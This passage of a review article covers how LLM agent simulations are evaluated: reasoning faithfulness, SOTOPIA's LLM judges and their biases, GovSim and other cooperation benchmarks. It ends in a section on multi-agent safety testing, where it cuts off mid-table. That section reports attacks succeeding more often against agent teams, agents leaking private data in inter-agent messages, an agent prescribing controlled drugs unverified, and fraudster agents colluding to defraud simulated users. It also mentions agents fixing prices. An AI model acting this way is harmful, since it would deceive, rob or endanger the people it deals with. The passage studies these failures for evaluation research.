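| **The reason matches Ben's** | It cites crime, and crime determines its answer | It cites crime, but the word "homeowner" in its persona determines its answer |
| **The reason differs from Ben's** | It cites rents, and rents determine its answer | It cites rents, but the word "homeowner" determines its answer |

To distinguish the two agents in the top row, a researcher could tell both that crime had fallen, because only the first should change its stance. Comparing their reasoning traces with Ben's interview would not reveal the difference.

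Researchers who want to explain human behaviour need both properties. Those who test AI agents mainly need faithfulness. For example, a company that reads a trading agent's trace to find out why it broke a deal gains little if the trace is only plausible.

### People's explanations are unreliable too

One objection to measuring reasoning is that people often don't know why they act. They may explain a choice after making it, or give a reason that sounds respectable. Li, Mo and colleagues say that self-reports do not give direct access to thinking, and Kim and Boggust warn against relying on them alone.

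Li, Wu and colleagues reply that human explanations, however imperfect, still draw on memories, values and beliefs about causes. They want agents to reproduce how people arrive at contradictory views, and don't expect perfect consistency. This goal is reasonable, but they need evidence for their claim that language models' explanations lack any such basis. Their reply also doesn't solve the measurement problem. If Ben talks about crime but mainly fears for the value of his house, an agent that cites crime will match his interview but mispredict his response to a guarantee on house prices.

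For many uses, predicting behaviour may be enough. A city that needs to know how many people will attend a hearing can compare a simulation's forecast with the number who turn up. Kim and Boggust agree that behaviour is the right test when a simulation is used only for prediction, but they want evidence about reasoning when researchers claim to explain behaviour or choose between interventions.

Even then, researchers can learn a lot without reading traces, by changing one condition at a time and comparing how people and agents respond. *HugAgent* comes close, but its participants only predicted how they would react to an imagined fall in rents. A stronger test would survey the same residents before and after rents actually fell. It would also need to vary other conditions, such as giving some residents a guarantee on house prices and others new crime figures, because Ben's continued opposition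 after a fall in rents could reflect fears about either house prices or crime.

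## How are conversations between agents scored?

Agents in a simulated society mostly talk, and conversations are harder to score than votes, payments or poker moves because most have no correct outcome to compare them with. Researchers therefore often have another language model read the transcript and rate it. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind.

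### How an episode runs

A SOTOPIA task combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each. GPT-4 drafted most of this material and the researchers corrected it. Each character has an age, an occupation, a personality, values and a secret, such as funding a student's education without anyone knowing. Agents playing strangers see nothing of each other's profile, those playing acquaintances see a few public facts, and those playing friends, relatives or partners see everything except the secrets. Neither agent sees the other's goal. There are 90 scenarios, each used with five pairs drawn from 40 characters, which makes 450 tasks.

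The agents then take turns. At each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, and a judge (originally GPT-4) rates each agent on seven dimensions.

In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so they cannot both fully succeed. Suppose one buyer calls the chair junk, lies about having seen a similar one for $50, and gets it for $80. Another buyer asks about the chair's history and pays $90. The last two columns show invented examples of the ratings they might receive.

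| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Hard bargain | Friendly purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its goal | 10 | 4 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 2 | 4 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent kept its secrets | 0 | 0 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | −3 | 2 |
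| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | −3 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money or goods gained or lost | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The first buyer has the higher goal score, but the second has the higher average. Each of the seven dimensions has a ten-point range, so all count equally in the average. Equal weighting is convenient, but a dealer who will never see the seller again might reasonably weigh the dimensions differently.

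Training can produce the same conflict between an agent's goal and its relationship with its partner. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) presents a training method whose main reward is the judge's goal rating. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the small model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it with a larger partner, Qwen3.5-35B. Goal achievement rose from 44.6% to 49.0%, but the relationship score fell from 32.1 to 17.8 on the study's scale. Their own method, which also rewards individual turns for qualities such as building rapport, raised goal achievement to 56.7% and the relationship score to 36.3, so training can improve both.

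### Does the test still separate models?

In 2023, scores for goal completion clearly differed between models. GPT-4 averaged 7.62, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2 5.38 and MPT-30b 4.10. Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with people on SOTOPIA-hard, the 20 tasks that were most difficult for GPT-4. People scored 6.15 when talking to each other and 5.95 when talking to GPT-4, which scored 4.85. Choosing tasks on which GPT-4 did badly made a gap in people's favour more likely, so these figures don't show that people were better in general. Still, the transcripts show some real weaknesses in GPT-4. In one sale, it opened by offering its target price of $454, so further bargaining could only push the price above its target. A human buyer opened at $400.

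Small models still score lower than large ones in later results. Wang's team used 259 test scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, which is derived from SOTOPIA. The small model Gemma-3-4B achieved 22.0% of its goals and GPT-5.5 achieved 57.0% when each was paired with the same weak partner, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.5 achieved 78.9% when paired with a copy of itself, so a score is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the partner.

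Scores are also hard to compare across papers. On the hard tasks, an agent trained with the Sotopia-RL method averages 3.0 for goal completion in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) and about 5.1 in the study by Wang and colleagues.

The judge's ratings now barely distinguish the strongest models from one another. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, adapted situations from SOTOPIA into 180 tasks whose outcome a program can check. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan it thinks they agreed on. The program checks the plan's feasibility, meaning that the two records match and meet both sides' private conditions. An LLM judge then checks whether the conversation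 supports the plan. A conversation that passes both checks is a verified success. Each task has two versions with different correct plans, so an agent that always offers to take over the pitch will fail one of them.

The table shows five of the 13 models, all with the small model Qwen3-8B as their partner.

| Model | Goal rating | Feasible plan | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 20.4% |
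| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% |

Twelve of the models have goal ratings between 9.12 and 9.75, although their verified success ranges from 50% to 83%. Luna even has a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini. Of the conversations rated 8 or more for the goal, 36% failed at least one check. The tasks are not the original SOTOPIA tasks, and one of the two checks also relies on an LLM judge. But GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra differ by 25 percentage points on the program's check alone, and by only 0.63 points out of 10 in their goal ratings.

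### How far can the judge be trusted?

In the original study, Zhou and colleagues had people rate about 200 episodes on the same dimensions as GPT-4. The first two columns of figures below give the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings. The last column gives kappa, which measures how much the human raters agreed beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people | Agreement among human raters |
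|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – | 0.95 |

GPT-4 judged goal completion best, and most later work relies on that dimension. Its weak results for believability are partly excusable, since people didn't agree on believability either. Its results for secrets and social rules are harder to excuse, because people mostly agreed and GPT-4 was too lenient. People may have agreed so closely on secrets because most conversations contain no leak and nearly everyone scores those 0. The correlation would then depend on the few leaks, which are the cases a judge needs to catch. More detailed scoring instructions did not help, and the correlation for social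 rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59 when they were used.

GPT-4 also scored weak agents higher than human raters did. Its average believability score for Llama-2's characters was 8.10, while the human average was 4.28. The two averages cover different sets of conversations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Training an agent on a judge's ratings can make those ratings less reliable. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on conversations that an LLM had rated highly. The model reached GPT-4's level of goal completion, but LLM judges overestimated agents trained this way. *Sotopia-RL* responds to this concern by reporting that its agent also improves with other judges and other partners. This makes it less likely that the agent is exploiting the quirks of one judge, but human ratings would be better evidence because different language models may have the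 same biases.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) lists three known biases of LLM judges: they are swayed by the order in which answers appear, prefer longer answers and favour their own output. The last bias may have affected the results of the study by Kang and colleagues, where Qwen3.8-Max was both the judge and one of the 13 competitors. It gave itself the fourth-highest goal rating but came seventh for verified success. The goal ratings are so close together that this difference in rank could easily be due to chance.

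Other recent studies have found different problems:

- In *E2SIM* (2026), a judge adapted from SOTOPIA rated ten characters in each of five versions of a 60-day simulation, and gave all 50 a believability score of exactly 9. It didn't have the characters' profiles, so it could not properly check whether they stayed in character, but it returned a confident score anyway.
- *SocialArena* (2026) compares judges with expert labels on 152 samples. Individual human raters matched the experts' labels 84% of the time, and every LLM judge did substantially worse.
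- *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, uses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 as judges. Their scores correlated at 0.80 over all 800 trials, but at only 0.47 on average among trials of the same chatbot.

The gap between the last two figures affects how researchers should report agreement. If one chatbot behaves much worse than another, two judges will notice, and their scores will correlate strongly overall. They may still disagree about which of that chatbot's conversations was worst. Judges that agree only overall are good enough to rank very different models, but not to show whether a new prompt improved one of them.

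The most favourable result comes from group games in which the rules determine the winner. He and colleagues found that SOTOPIA's scoring method agreed with the outcome in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. But a judge can often see who won from the record of a finished game. In an ordinary conversation, it has to work out whether anyone succeeded, and Kang's results suggest that judges fail at this.

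### When one model writes both parts

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading score if the conversation was easier than it looks. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran SOTOPIA's tasks in three ways. In "script" mode, one model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation at once. In "agents" mode, two agents talked to each other, and each had only its own character's private information. In "mindreaders" mode, the two agents also had each other's.

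| Average goal rating | Script | Mindreaders | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.44 | 7.45 | 6.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.40 | 8.30 | 7.49 |

Human raters also found the scripts more natural, because separate agents tended to be wordy and repetitive. A researcher who saw only the scripts would conclude that the models were socially skilled.

One task shows how a script can reach the right answer without any social skill. Two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, each have a list of five friends and must find out whether they share one. Only Jacob is on both lists. In the script, Donovan soon asks, "do you know Jacob?" A random pick from his own list would be Jacob one time in five, but the model writing his lines had access to both lists. On a scale from 0 (the start of the conversation) to 1 (the end), the shared friend's name first came up at 0.13 on average in scripts and at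 0.39 in conversations between separate agents.

Bargaining shows a second problem. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents, who often walked away. The mindreaders did significantly worse than the scripts, so knowing the other side's limit was not enough to match them. A single writer also controls both characters, so neither can hold out against it. In the sale of the antique chair, such a writer can always produce a friendly deal, even though at least one side must miss its target.

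These habits carry over to models trained on scripts. Zhou, Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and then tested it in agents mode. The model's goal rating rose from 6.95 to 7.93. Its share of completed sales rose from 30% to 93%, apparently because it had learned to agree to deals rather than to bargain. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, a task in which it had to ask questions and could no longer see the answer.

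Readers can't always tell which mode a study used. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to search Smallville's code to find that an early version used one model to write both sides of a conversation. They propose a "simulation card" on which researchers would state, among other things, what each agent can see.

### Success or human likeness?

SOTOPIA's average combines goal completion, which measures success, with believability, which is meant to measure human likeness, but greater success can make an agent less humanlike. People scored about 6 out of 10 for goal completion on the hard tasks, so an agent that improves from 6 to 9 becomes a less accurate model of a person as it gets better at negotiating. The social-rules score has the same problem. The GPT-4 judge found no breaches by GPT-4 on those tasks but some by people, who averaged −0.10 when paired with each other and −0.60 when paired with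 GPT-4. An agent that never breaks a rule therefore gets the best possible score, even though it behaves less like the people it may be standing in for.

Giving believability more weight would not solve this, because the rating hardly reflects human likeness. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report that on the hard tasks GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8, yet the judge gave GPT-4 a believability score of 9.25 and people talking to each other 9.10. Human raters also scored them almost the same, giving GPT-4 8.48 and people 8.43.

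A company that wants an agent to negotiate for its customers should reward success, with limits on lying and on damage to relationships. A researcher who simulates a market needs agents that overpay, lose patience and walk away about as often as people do, so scoring them requires a comparison with human conversations on the same tasks. SOTOPIA's baseline has only 20 conversations between people, one for each hard task, which is too few to show how often people do these things.

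## How is cooperation among agents measured?

Cooperation is easier to score than conversation when agents share something countable, such as the fish in a lake, because a program can record what each agent takes and what remains. Researchers still have to decide which numbers represent cooperation and which partners to test the agents with.

### A lake that can run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which five agents share a resource that regrows. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons and the lake collapses. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories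 on a river, use the same arithmetic.

The sustainable catch is half of whatever is in the lake. From a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each, leave 50, and start the next month with 100 again. Suppose they take 12 tons each instead:

| Month | Fish at the start | Sustainable catch | Actual catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
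| 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent catches an extra 2 tons a month, the lake is empty in three months. Each agent ends with 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year of sustainable fishing.

GovSim scores this run in several ways. Its survival time is 3 months, and it counts as a failure in the survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12. The gain is 32 tons per agent. Efficiency is the total catch divided by the most the lake could have yielded, here 160/600, or 27%. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

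equality = 1 − Σ |*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R<sub>j</sub>*| / (2 × *n* × Σ *R<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s total catch, *n* is the number of agents, and the first sum covers every ordered pair. The group above scores 100% for equality because all five agents had the same total catch, even though they ruined themselves. The last measure, over-usage, is the share of catches above the sustainable limit. Taken literally, the published formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, so it would give an over-usage of zero in this example.

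GPT-4o did best in the original study, with its groups surviving the year in 8 of 15 runs and gaining an average of 66 tons. Claude 3 Opus survived in 47% of runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most of the other models never did. Those models are now old, but the study gives a lasting reason for caution about what the score measures. Piatti and colleagues separately tested whether each model could choose a sustainable catch on its own, and accuracy on that test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models. A group may therefore empty the lake because its agents cannot foresee the result, even if they are not especially greedy.

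Agents survived an average of four months longer when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to their memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. The researchers attribute the improvement to "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also included the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out, so the number alone might have helped as much. Conversation also helped, since agents overused the resource by 22% when the researchers removed the monthly discussion.

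### The group's welfare or each agent's payoff?

A group can sustain a lake while dividing the catch unequally. If four agents take 5 tons a month and the fifth takes 30, the lake survives and efficiency is 100%, but the fifth agent ends the year with 360 tons and the others with 60 each, so equality is 60%. Piatti and colleagues report their measures separately because no single number describes such a game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines GovSim's measures into one weighted score that favours survival and low over-usage. This makes groups easier to rank, but the weights determine how much inequality a highly rated group can have.

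Measuring only survival can also miss what happened to individual members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a similar fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover a shortfall from savings. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent dropped out for this reason. The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Even when the lake could feed everyone, groups succeeded in only 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

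When the lake could not feed all five members, groups with laws succeeded in 2.5% of runs. Turning on extended thinking raised this to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), as did giving the group a reserve of 100 units. With extended thinking, all 11 successful groups survived by expelling members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with the reserve kept everyone. The success rates are identical because Rehm's measure counts starvation as a failure but not expulsion. Judging how the members fared also requires knowing how many were left.

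The amount agents contribute is not a reliable measure of their welfare. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a 15-round public goods game in which they could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens and GPT-4o agents contributed 13.7, but the GPT-4o agents earned more per round (48.1 tokens against 46.8). This is probably because punishment costs both sides tokens and the GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished.

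Other researchers score each agent by what it earns for itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. Payoffs were rescaled so that an agent gets 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. When agents could sign contracts that attached payments to their choices, the six models averaged 0.80, with Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning at 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.56. In these games the total is highest when everyone cooperates, so a model can earn more than 1 only if others earn less than 1.

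Someone choosing an agent to bargain on their behalf might reasonably prefer Gemini for its individual payoff of 1.14. A marketplace designer would care more about the group average of 0.80 and how unequal the agents' payoffs were. Unlike the group average, though, individual payoff indicates whether cooperation would last if users could switch to more profitable models.

### When everyone wants the same thing

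Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them is tempted to defect. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses four games in which partners win or lose together. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and deliver onion soup. In Hanabi, players build five sequences of cards for at most 25 points. Each player sees only the other's hand and must rely on a limited number of hints. The other two games are a chase and an escape through a maze.

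GPT-4-turbo beat programs trained for Overcooked in three of five kitchens. In Hanabi it averaged 13.3 points, while programs specialised for that game averaged about 24. Its Hanabi score fell to 10.3 when the researchers removed a step in which it interpreted its partner's behaviour before choosing a move, and to 4.3 when they also removed a final check of the move.

To find out why agents fail, Agashe and colleagues chose 66 difficult situations from the games and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. For example, if one cook is about to put the third and last onion into the pot, the questions might ask how many onions are already there, what that cook intends to do, and what the other cook should do next. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the questions about the environment correctly but fewer than 40% of those about the best move, with its accuracy on partners' intentions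 in between. Newer models may do much better, but separate questions remain useful because a final score doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the kitchen or its partner. Even so, a wrong answer about the best move can result from a wrong belief about the partner as well as from poor planning.

### Milestones, messages and networks

In larger teams, researchers also want to know who did the work. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, divided tasks such as writing a research proposal, fixing a database and building in the game Minecraft into milestones. A language model monitors the run and records which agents contributed to each one. The milestone score is

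(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n<sub>N</sub>*) / (*N* × *M*)

where *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of milestones to which agent *j* contributed, *N* is the number of agents and *M* is the number of milestones.

This formula penalises division of labour. If five agents reach ten milestones and only one agent works on each, the score is 10/50, or 0.2. If all five work on every milestone, the score is 1, even if the finished product is the same. Adding five idle agents to the first team would halve its score. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, notes that adding agents can lower performance in this benchmark. Extra agents may well interfere with one another, but the milestone score could also fall because it is divided by a larger *N*.

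A language model rates the team's communication and planning, and the coordination score is the average of these two ratings. A separate task score measures the quality of the result. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on coordination than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (75 against 54) but far lower on the task (0.21 against 6.12). Zhu and colleagues conclude that good coordination cannot make up for a lack of ability at the task. The language model may also have rated discussions highly for sounding organised, a familiar problem when language models rate conversations.

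The benchmark also varies who can talk to whom. In a star network, one planner directs everyone, and a tree adds further layers of planners. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next, and in a graph, agents talk directly to one another. The graph worked best for research tasks, but a chain might suit a task whose steps depend on one another.

### Copies or strangers?

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms that all five agents in GovSim run on the same model. Copies of a model share habits, which can make cooperation look easier than it would be with different agents. In Hanabi, the specialised program SAD scored 23.7 with a copy of itself but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar programs, because it had learned conventions that they did not share. GPT-4-turbo scored only 13.7 with a copy of itself, but it did better than SAD with the same two programs,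 scoring 15.0 and 12.0. Each figure comes from only three games.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 NeurIPS contest that mainly tested how agents dealt with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-five teams entered agents built with Google DeepMind's Concordia library. Every entry used the small model Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it. They practised on public scenarios and then faced 14 hidden ones. The scenarios were about friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants on a reality show.

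Each entry played in two modes. In resident mode, the entry controlled most characters and agents written by the organisers controlled a few. In visitor mode, the organisers' agents controlled most characters and the entry controlled a few. In the strike scenario, a visitor might have to recognise that its colleagues are about to walk out, then join them, while residents might have to keep a strike going when a few colleagues stay at work. In most scenarios, an agent could do well only by finding outcomes that benefited everyone, but the organisers included some uncooperative partners to expose agents that trusted everybody.

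The organisers rescaled each result to a scale from 0, the theoretical minimum, to 1, the maximum. They ranked entries by Elo rating, as in chess, where a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. Elo ratings depend only on which agent did better, not by how much, which helps when scenarios have different scales. The ratings can be unstable when agents are closely matched, so the organisers also tried three other ranking methods, and the same three entries ranked highest each time. The leading entries then played one another to decide the winner.

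The average score was 0.426, and only five entries did significantly better than a standard "rational agent" supplied for comparison. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries beat the standard agent mainly in persuasion, and the worst were bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these skills before the contest, so they did not fit the explanation to the results. But Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant output, and several teams reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, so the contest is better evidence about overfitting to known partners than about the limits of current models.

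*CoopEval* tests newer models in every combination. When the same agents met repeatedly, their payoffs averaged 0.59 on a scale from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (1). The average fell to 0.32 when partners changed every round and agents could see only a record of a new partner's past behaviour, and to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. Payoffs may have fallen because partners were unfamiliar, but also because an agent whose partner changes every round cannot reward or punish that partner later.

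Scores against strangers also depend on which strangers a researcher chooses. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which successful models become more common. In its simplest form, if two models each make up half the population and earn 3 points and 1 point, their shares become 75% and 25%. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second in an equal mix of the six models but second to last after the population had adapted. A company that runs identical agents can learn a lot from tests with copies, but if its agents will deal with other companies' agents, it also needs tests with several mixtures of strangers.

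### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Some early results suggested that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single-round public goods game 100 times per condition and cooperated less as its prompt required more reasoning steps. In the game with punishments, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that four ordinary models gave 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while versions of o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, gave 5.4 to 12.6.

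But o3-mini gave more as its reasoning setting increased, from 9.3 tokens on low to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The trend is uncertain because the last figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that something else in the models' training may explain the gap between the two groups.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) offers a better comparison because some of its 25 models appear both with and without extended thinking. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Differences between developers and generations were far larger. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

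Affonso's highest cooperation rate, 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is not directly comparable with GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%. Opus and eight other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per condition, while the 16 cheaper models also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often against more cooperative opponents. The comparisons of models with and without thinking avoid this problem because those models all faced the same range of opponents. Instructions also affect cooperation. In earlier tests, changing only the layout of a persona could move it by 75 points.

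In *CoopEval*, the five recent models nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so defecting was the correct way to follow it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no such goal, so the two studies measure slightly different things. The evidence suggests that reasoning can make some models less cooperative, especially in single-round games, but not that reasoning models cooperate less in general.

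### Good judgement or agreeableness?

Readers can learn little from a cooperation rate unless they know whom the agent was playing with. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner exploited the model but cooperated just often enough to encourage further cooperation. Together, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Their overall rate of about 54% would not distinguish them from agents that choose at random.

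The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The three newer models always cooperated, while the older Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did so only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' defections were therefore mistakes. An agent that cooperates with everyone would also pass this test, so the test is informative only alongside one with an exploitative partner. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in more than reasoning. They also asked the newer models, but not the older ones in the main runs, to explain every decision.

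Affonso separates cooperation according to what the other player did in the previous round:

| Model | Cooperation after the other cooperated | Cooperation after the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

A purely agreeable agent would have 100% in both columns. Llama had the strangest result: it cooperated slightly more with players who had just defected than with those who had just cooperated. It was also the most generous model in the public goods game with punishments, so a high rate in one game is poor evidence that a model is cooperative in general. Even a rate near 100% is ambiguous. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time regardless of how many past rounds it could see, while GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 99% with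 one visible round to 25% with 80. Gemma's steady rate might reflect patience, or it might reflect a failure to react to anything.

Being exploitable has a cost that group averages can hide. GPT-4o's cooperation in *CoopEval*'s single-round dilemmas left it with an average payoff of −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, and replicator dynamics eliminated it from the population. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and the average gain from 66 to 35 tons. In one of the better runs, the group talked the newcomer into taking less. Agents that can do this are more useful than agents that merely restrain themselves. (Agents can also cooperate against outsiders, for instance by fixing prices, so a high rate is not always welcome.)

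Cooperation in the last round is harder to judge. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected. With de Melo and colleagues' payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5 and cuts the partner's payoff from 5 to 2. GPT-5.2's choice is right if an agent should maximise its points. But a partner who expects that defection may defect a round earlier, and a partner who knows that Claude will cooperate to the end can safely exploit Claude. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round when its generous partner had a good reputation, but Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which included no information about reputation.

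Retaliating against every defection isn't ideal either, because agents sometimes misread a move or make a mistake. If two agents copy each other's last move in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a single accidental defection makes them take turns exploiting each other, and they average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Two agents that never forgive soon get only 1 point each per round. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.3% in the table is close to never forgiving, so the model could do very well against exploiters but badly with a cooperative partner that defects once by mistake. A benchmark could test for this by inserting a single random defection and counting how many rounds the pair takes to return to cooperation.

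## How is safety tested in a society of agents?

Agents that cooperate well can also cooperate in doing harm, and testing one model at a time may not reveal it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 1% of the time. A tester who runs it ten times will probably see nothing wrong. In a group of 256 such agents, at least one will break the rule in 92% of rounds, even if they all act independently. If the others copy what they see, it is hard to predict the group's behavior from the 1% rate.

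Agents in a group also encounter instructions, opportunities and provocations that a lone agent never does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that measured the difference. In *SafeAgents* (2025), attacks on one set of tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central coordinator. In *AgentLeak* (2026), auditors who checked only the final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also leaked information in their messages to one another. A milder group effect appeared in the naming game, where whole populations settled on letters that single agents had not favoured at first.

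### Scenario tests

Many safety tests put an agent in a written situation and check what it does. For *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote or adapted 132 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. Each pairs a simulated user with one AI agent that can use tools. In one, a user asks a telemedicine agent for a controlled drug, and the agent may prescribe it without verification. GPT-4o plays the user, simulates the tools' responses and judges the outcome against a checklist for that scenario. It also checks for operational, content-related, societal and legal harms, and any one of these makes the episode count as risky.

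In HAICOSYSTEM, 62% of episodes across 12 models were risky. Zhou and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this is not the rate at which agents cause harm in ordinary use. With one older collection of attack prompts, GPT-4-turbo failed up to three times as often in a conversation as in a single exchange, but with a collection published after the model's release, conversation did not raise the risk. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training had covered the older prompts, in which case the single exchanges partly tested whether it recognised them. Conversation could also make agents safer, because well-meaning users sometimes supplied information that prevented a mistake. HAICOSYSTEM pairs one user with one agent, so it does not test safety in a society of agents.

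Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested a larger group by adding private messages to the social network simulator OASIS and populating it with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters' prompt instructs them to get as many users as possible to transfer money. They post offers in public, build trust in private messages and then request payment. They can also secretly exchange information about their targets.

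The benchmark has two measures of success:

conversation rate = private conversations that end in fraud / all private conversations between fraudsters and users

population rate = users defrauded / all users

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
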